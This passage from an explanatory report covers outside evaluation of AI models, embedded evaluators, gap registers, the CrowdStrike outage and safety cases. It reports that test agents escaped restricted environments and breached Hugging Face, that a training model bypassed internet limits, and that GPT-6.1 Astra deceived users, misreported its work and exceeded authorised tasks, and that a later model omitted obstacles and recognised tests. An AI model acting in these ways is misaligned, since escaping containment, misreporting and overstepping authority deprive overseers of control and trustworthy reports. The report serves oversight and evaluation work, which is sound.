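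Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies have a strong incentive to sign because EU regulators assume that those that follow the Code comply with the AI Act, the law behind it. CSET reported in July 2025 that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral AI supported the Code and that Meta had refused to sign it.

### Microsoft's objection

*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry paper on an earlier draft of the Code, objects to giving outside evaluators sufficient time, engineering help, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access. It argues that these demands go far beyond current practice, in which developers let selected assessors use a model under strict security and confidentiality rules. It proposes that the Code recognise other methods after release, such as outside research and rewards for people who report faults. The paper is unsigned, but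 an entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), shows that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent it to the economy ministry on 10 February 2025.

That April, Microsoft developed the argument in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. It wanted outside testing to be optional, because the AI Act allows companies to test internally or externally. It also said that few people are qualified to assess large-scale risks, that the science of evaluation is immature, and that compulsory outside tests would use up scarce resources without a clear benefit. Microsoft said the Code should encourage outside tests before release only if a model poses new risks, the developer lacks the expertise to assess them, and it can find qualified outsiders.

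The shortage of evaluators is a fair point, and the final Code allows for it by excusing companies that look for evaluators and find none. It also asks for "adequate" rather than "non-restrictive" access and requires security precautions. Microsoft's condition about expertise is harder to defend. A developer with excellent staff still wants to sell its model, so independent evaluators are valuable even if they know no more than the developer's staff. Paying people to report faults after release is also useful, but customers are already using the model by then.

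Microsoft also asked that companies test only in languages they claim to support, since good tests in other languages are scarce. This would save money, but a model may also work in a language its developer does not claim to support, and both attackers and nurses can use it in that language. A developer that does not test the language should at least say so in the card.

### How far companies have let evaluators in

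In September 2026 Anthropic promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to do the same. Both companies have since taken steps toward this, but on different terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started giving such access to a team from METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, says that six METR staff have company computers and office space.

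OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The fullest published terms are for Apollo Research, which will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo Research describes its work in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

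| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | six people | six people for four months |
| Access | roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | agreed claims, models and periods |
| What the company can withhold | customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | material that raises technical, security or intellectual-property problems |
| Control over publication | no veto on findings; narrowly defined redactions | no redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable; confidential evidence can go |
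| Evaluator's right of reply | may question redactions publicly | may explain how redactions and limits affect its conclusions |

METR's access is close to what Anthropic promised, but METR is only one evaluator. Anthropic said its other partnerships were at an early stage, according to CNA. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The consulting company Accenture is a more awkward choice because Anthropic pays for its work directly and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on it financially. Accenture may well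 meet that test, since it has many other clients, but it still has a reason to please Anthropic.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Apollo Research can speak only to authorised employees whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further restriction that bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo's team can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, the team may say so.

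Of the other three, METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. METR will set its own priorities within that run. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of how well models follow their developers' intentions. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

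Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that none of this amounts to the employee-level access that Altman pledged. OpenAI presents the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September and that asks for less than Altman pledged. The published terms support Mowshowitz's argument, because an evaluator limited to agreed claims cannot follow a problem into parts of the company that the terms leave out. But these terms are for a first phase, and Apollo Research had not said when its work would start, so nobody could yet judge what the access would reveal.

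Evaluators' right to describe the restrictions on their work may turn out to be the most useful term for outside readers. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. If an evaluator can state which questions it could not investigate and why, an auditor can record those gaps instead of guessing at them. But the companies still choose their evaluators and can decline to renew an agreement with one that embarrasses them.

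### Whether outside testing should begin during training

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims could already do harm during training or internal tests. Some evaluators therefore want outside testing during training instead of right before release. The Hugging Face breach fits this argument because it happened before the public had access to the main model involved. Apollo would get more work if developers agreed, but Hobbhahn's reasoning does not depend on that.

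Microsoft's April paper contains the main opposing argument, although that argument concerned developers' own reports to regulators. A draft of the Code would have required companies to submit forecasts of a model's abilities and risks four weeks after first notifying the authorities, usually before training had finished. Microsoft said these forecasts would give a premature and misleading picture, because later training changes how a model behaves. The same objection applies to outside tests of a checkpoint, because it differs from the model that customers eventually receive.

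Both arguments can be right, because the tests protect different people. An early test can protect the developer's staff and anyone whose computers the unfinished model might reach, but it cannot establish that the finished model is safe to sell. A test just before release can help protect customers, though it comes too late to prevent harm during training.

Developers have given outsiders early versions of models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o and o3, so early access is feasible. The Code requires companies to run lighter tests at chosen points throughout development and a full assessment before sale, but the lighter tests do not have to meet its standards for outside evaluators. A company could therefore follow the Code without letting any outsider see a model during training.

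Testing at both stages means dividing the evaluators' time. If a team with the shared connection above spent a quarter of its 28 days on a checkpoint, it would complete about 302 tasks on the final model instead of 403, and its upper limit after a clean run would rise from 0.7 to 1.0 per cent. That loss is modest, and in return the team gets a chance to find a serious problem while the developer can still change the training. A team with only five days has much less time to divide.

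Early testing is also risky, since the evaluators may be the first people to give the model difficult tasks and powerful tools. Chan says that earlier tests, tighter isolation and monitoring all help, but it is hard to build a secure container for something much smarter than its builders. Evaluators can reduce the risk by removing tools and connections, but this makes the test less like the conditions in which people will use the model.

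## Recording what was not tested and deciding on release

However well a team divides its budget, some items will still be untested on the release date. The people who approve the release need to know which ones. A gap register lists what the team did not test, why, what could happen as a result and who accepted the risk.

### Two entries for the medication assistant

| | Tired pharmacists | Two orders at once |
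|---|---|---|
| Untested item | approval of orders in the last two hours of a night shift | two orders for the same drug awaiting approval together |
| Reason | the study would take three weeks, and the team cut it to save money | the test system holds only one order per patient |
| Worst credible result | a pharmacist approves a tenfold overdose and the patient dies | the patient exceeds the daily limit for several days and suffers liver damage |
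| Evidence in place of a test | daytime trials with pharmacists who knew about them | trials of the dose checker with one order at a time |
| Owner | chief pharmacist | supplier's head of engineering |
| Expiry date | 31 March, or any earlier change to the approval screen | release day |

The worst credible result is the most serious outcome that people who know the work find believable. If the team recorded the most likely result instead, the entry for tired pharmacists might be "a short delay", and nobody would examine it further.

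The evidence in both entries is weak, and the register makes this easy to see. A reader can compare "night shift" with "daytime trials" and object. If the team has no evidence, it should write "none".

The owner needs the authority to pay for a test or delay the release. Otherwise, the entry only records who to blame. The owner's acceptance of the risk lapses on the expiry date, and the team must then either deal with the gap or justify accepting it again. Without an expiry date, a gap that the hospital accepted for one month can last for years. An update to the language model should also end every acceptance that relied on trials of the previous version.

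### Choosing what to do about a gap

| Choice | What speaks for it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Test more | gives direct evidence | costs time and money |
| Change the design | can remove the hazard altogether | the new design needs testing too |
| Restrict use | keeps most of the benefit and takes effect at once | people may ignore the restriction |
| Release in stages with monitoring | shows how the system behaves in real conditions, including ones nobody listed | the first users bear the risk |
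| Accept the risk | saves effort when the harm is small and easy to undo | can become a habit |
| Withhold release | prevents harm to users when nothing else will | users go without the benefits |

For the two simultaneous orders, changing the design looks best. The supplier would have to lock the patient's record so that the assistant checks and writes one order at a time, then test the lock with two orders a tenth of a second apart. Repeating the dose check just before the record link writes each order would not reliably prevent the fault, because two orders that arrive together could both pass the second check before either is written to the record.

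Software cannot make staff less tired, so the hospital might restrict the assistant to day shifts until the night study has been run. The hospital could also combine options, much as DOT&E approves many weapons test plans with conditions.

### When monitoring cannot replace a test

Limited release can reveal faults that good tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company trained to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. OpenAI argues that developers need both tests and a limited, monitored release because test conditions never perfectly match real use.

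However, a small release can take a long time to reveal a rare fault. Suppose the hospital starts with one ward that handles 200 orders a day, and the assistant makes a dangerous error once in 2,000 orders. The chance of at least one such error reaches 95 per cent after about 6,000 orders, or 30 days. If staff notice only one error in five, the chance that they have noticed at least one takes 150 days to reach 95 per cent.

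Monitoring is a poor substitute for a test if the harm is irreversible, because it can prevent deaths only after the first one. It also works badly when harm takes time to appear. If the hospital learns of an error only after 60 days, the ward will have handled another 12,000 orders by then.

Monitoring after release also comes too late if the harm happens during development, as it did when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face.

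OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to training. In its simulation of that breach, the new system could have raised the first alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face, according to ANI's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. The result is encouraging, but the company was replaying an incident it already understood.

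A fast alert is useful only if somebody acts on it. On 20 September 2026, a model in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert. In August, OpenAI had said it expected its teams to pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

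### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between two parts of its Falcon software, which watches computers for signs of attack.

CrowdStrike occasionally replaces the Falcon program itself and frequently sends it small data files that specify what to look for. In February 2024, a new version of the program added a template for detecting attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. The template defined 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20 values.

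The test data hid this mismatch. In the tests, and in the first few files that CrowdStrike sent to customers, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which accepts anything, so the program never had to look up a 21st value. One of the new entries sent on 19 July required a specific match in that field. When the program looked for the value, it read memory past the end of its list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike also had a tool for checking each data file before release, but had built it on the assumption that the program would supply all 21 values.

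One test with something other than a wildcard in the last field would have found this fault, without testers having to try an unusual combination. Several months of successful use did not reveal it because the files used in that time had the same wildcard.

CrowdStrike's customers could stay on an older version of the program, but the company sent the data files to everyone at once because a customer who waits for a file is exposed to the attack it describes. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers that had already crashed needed repair by hand. If the company had first sent the file to 1 per cent of the affected computers and waited for the results, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

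After the outage, CrowdStrike added a check on the number of fields when engineers build the program, and another to stop the program from reading past the end of its list. It widened its tests to include specific values in every field and corrected the checking tool. It also began to release data files in stages, gave customers more control over when they receive them, and hired two outside firms to review the program. The check on reading past the end is probably the most valuable technical repair because it can prevent a crash from a mismatch no tester has thought of.

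### Calculating what a test is worth

A team can compare the price of a test with the loss it is likely to prevent:

expected saving = chance that the fault exists × chance that the test finds it × cost of the fault

Suppose it costs $60,000 to run the 29,956 trials needed to claim fewer than one failure in 10,000 requests. If the system has a fault that would cost the hospital $4 million, this test has an 80 per cent chance of finding it. If the fault has a 5 per cent chance of existing, the expected saving is 0.05 × 0.8 × $4 million = $160,000, which is $100,000 more than the test costs. The test breaks even when the chance of the fault is $60,000 ÷ (0.8 × $4 million), or about 1.9 per cent.

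| Chance that the fault exists | Expected saving | Saving minus price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $16,000 | −$44,000 |
| 1% | $32,000 | −$28,000 |
| 5% | $160,000 | $100,000 |
| 10% | $320,000 | $260,000 |

The calculation can also help a team decide when to stop testing. Out of 1,000 similar systems, 50 would have the fault, and the test would find it in 40 of them. Of the 960 that passed, ten would still have the fault, or about 1 per cent. A second test, equally good and independent of the first, would save only about $33,000 on average, so it would not be worth another $60,000.

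The probabilities in this calculation are guesses. An engineer who puts the chance of the fault at 1 per cent will reject the test, while one who puts it at 5 per cent will pay for it, and the hospital may have no data to show which is right. The 80 per cent chance that the test finds the fault is also a guess. If the true figure is 40 per cent, the break-even chance of the fault doubles to about 3.8 per cent. The formula also leaves out the cost of repairs, and it assumes that the hospital will act on a bad result, since the test saves nothing otherwise.

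A fixed limit may be better for a fault that could kill. The $4 million covers the hospital's loss but not the harm to the patient, and a manager who wants to release the assistant can find someone willing to guess 1 per cent. The hospital could instead decide before testing not to release the assistant until trials support a claim of fewer than one tenfold overdose in 10,000 orders.

Someone still has to choose that number, and a strict limit may require tests that cost far more than they save. If no test could show that the system meets the limit, such as one failure in a billion orders, the limit would in effect ban the system unless the hospital accepted other kinds of evidence. But a limit chosen in advance is harder to relax when the release date is close.

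### Declaring the assumptions behind AI evaluations

Gaps in AI evaluations often lie in the reasoning that connects a test result to a claim of safety. Evaluators usually test for a dangerous ability with safer substitute tasks, and if the model fails them, the developer concludes that it probably lacks the ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that this conclusion depends on three assumptions about the model under test:

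- the evaluators have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm;
- a model that fails the substitute task cannot do the dangerous one, even by another route;
- the evaluators have drawn out the model's full abilities.

The last assumption has failed badly at least once. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a security test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of a class of software flaws. When researchers at a project called Naptime gave the same model better tools and procedures, it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. The first score measured what the testers had managed to get from the model, which was far less than it could do.

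Developers also use evaluations to forecast what future models will be able to do, which requires further assumptions. For example, they may watch for a milder ability that they expect to appear before a dangerous one. If the two appear together, or if they test too rarely, the warning will come too late.

Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, except where publication would be dangerous. Outside experts would review the justifications. Development would have to stop if these were inadequate or if an evaluation revealed unacceptable danger. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold with very high probability.

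The requirement to publish is easier to accept than the requirement to stop. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions, particularly for AI systems that might act against their developers' wishes. Their rule would therefore halt work on high-risk models now if applied strictly. People who accept their view of the danger may welcome that, but a regulator who doesn't could still require the list. Barnett and Thiergart also want evaluations to continue where the assumptions are unjustified, provided nobody uses the results to argue that a model is safe.

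### Safety cases

A list of assumptions is more useful as part of a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as one way for developers of the most advanced models to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

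For the medication assistant, the main claim might be that it is safe enough to handle orders on adult wards. This could depend on two smaller claims, that the dose checker stops nearly all tenfold overdoses and that pharmacists catch most of the rest. The hospital would have thousands of trials to support the claim about the checker, but only daytime trials for the claim about pharmacists, so the gap register entry about night shifts belongs under the second claim. A reader can then see which claim the gap weakens, and that the hospital could fix the argument by limiting the main claim to adult wards during the day.

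The hospital would have to write this case with its supplier, because the 2024 paper doesn't cover companies that build products on other developers' models, and a model developer can't know how tired the hospital's pharmacists will be.

A well-organised safety case can still be wrong, because the people who write it usually want the release to go ahead and may collect evidence for the claim instead of looking for evidence against it. OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September 2026 for the reinforcement learning stage of training include two precautions against this, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*: recorded dissents, in which staff imagine how the training could go wrong, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The guidelines also call for a complete account of residual risks. Mowshowitz thinks they would be a large improvement,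 but worries about their reliance on lists.

OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted that OpenAI's guidelines did not cover the release of a finished model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) said that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to customers.

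### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Internal tests had found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and did not always tell users accurately what it had or had not done. They also found that it went beyond the tasks users had authorised without asking, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

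The new model was better in one respect, as it was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. A persistent model may also be more likely to push past a limit, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the decision to shelve it as a trade-off. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes her as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base, so it did not lose all the work.

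Withholding the model delayed OpenAI's next release by only a few weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported. The company's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the new model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it acts as people intend. But the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which is similar to one of the faults that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, which makes its good results less convincing.

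The decision is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a planned launch because of a bad test result. But OpenAI had run the tests and knew what was wrong, so we can't learn from this case how developers treat gaps in testing. The harder case is a model that passes every test it was given but was never given an important one, because then nobody has a bad result to cite.

### The cost of delay

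Nobody can test everything, so a team that treated every gap as a reason to stop would never release anything. Delay also does harm. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's stricter security caused significant costs and delays to its research, and monitoring added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covered, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If a new product is safer than what people use now, delaying it also leaves them exposed to the greater risk for longer.

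This is a good argument against demanding complete tests, but it does not justify leaving gaps unrecorded. Suppose the medication assistant would prevent two serious errors a month, so that delaying it for the three-week night study would allow about 1.4 errors. The hospital's pharmacists estimate a 10 per cent chance that night approvals are unsafe, and think that unsafe approvals would cause 30 serious errors before anyone noticed. Immediate release would then cause three errors on average, so waiting is better. If they estimated the chance at 2 per cent, immediate release would cause 0.6 errors on average and would be better than waiting.

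Using the assistant only by day during the study may be better than either. If a third of the benefit comes at night, the restriction would allow about 0.5 errors and avoid the risk from tired pharmacists. These numbers are all rough guesses. But if the team had not recorded that it skipped the night study, the managers would have compared the benefits of release with a risk of zero.

A register can also cause problems. Staff may fill it with trivial entries that managers sign without reading, and lawyers may warn that a recorded gap could be used against the hospital after an accident. A public register could show attackers where to look, and the Pentagon has stated the same worry about its test reports. The hospital can limit these problems by listing the most severe gaps first and showing sensitive entries only to the people who approve the release and an independent reviewer.
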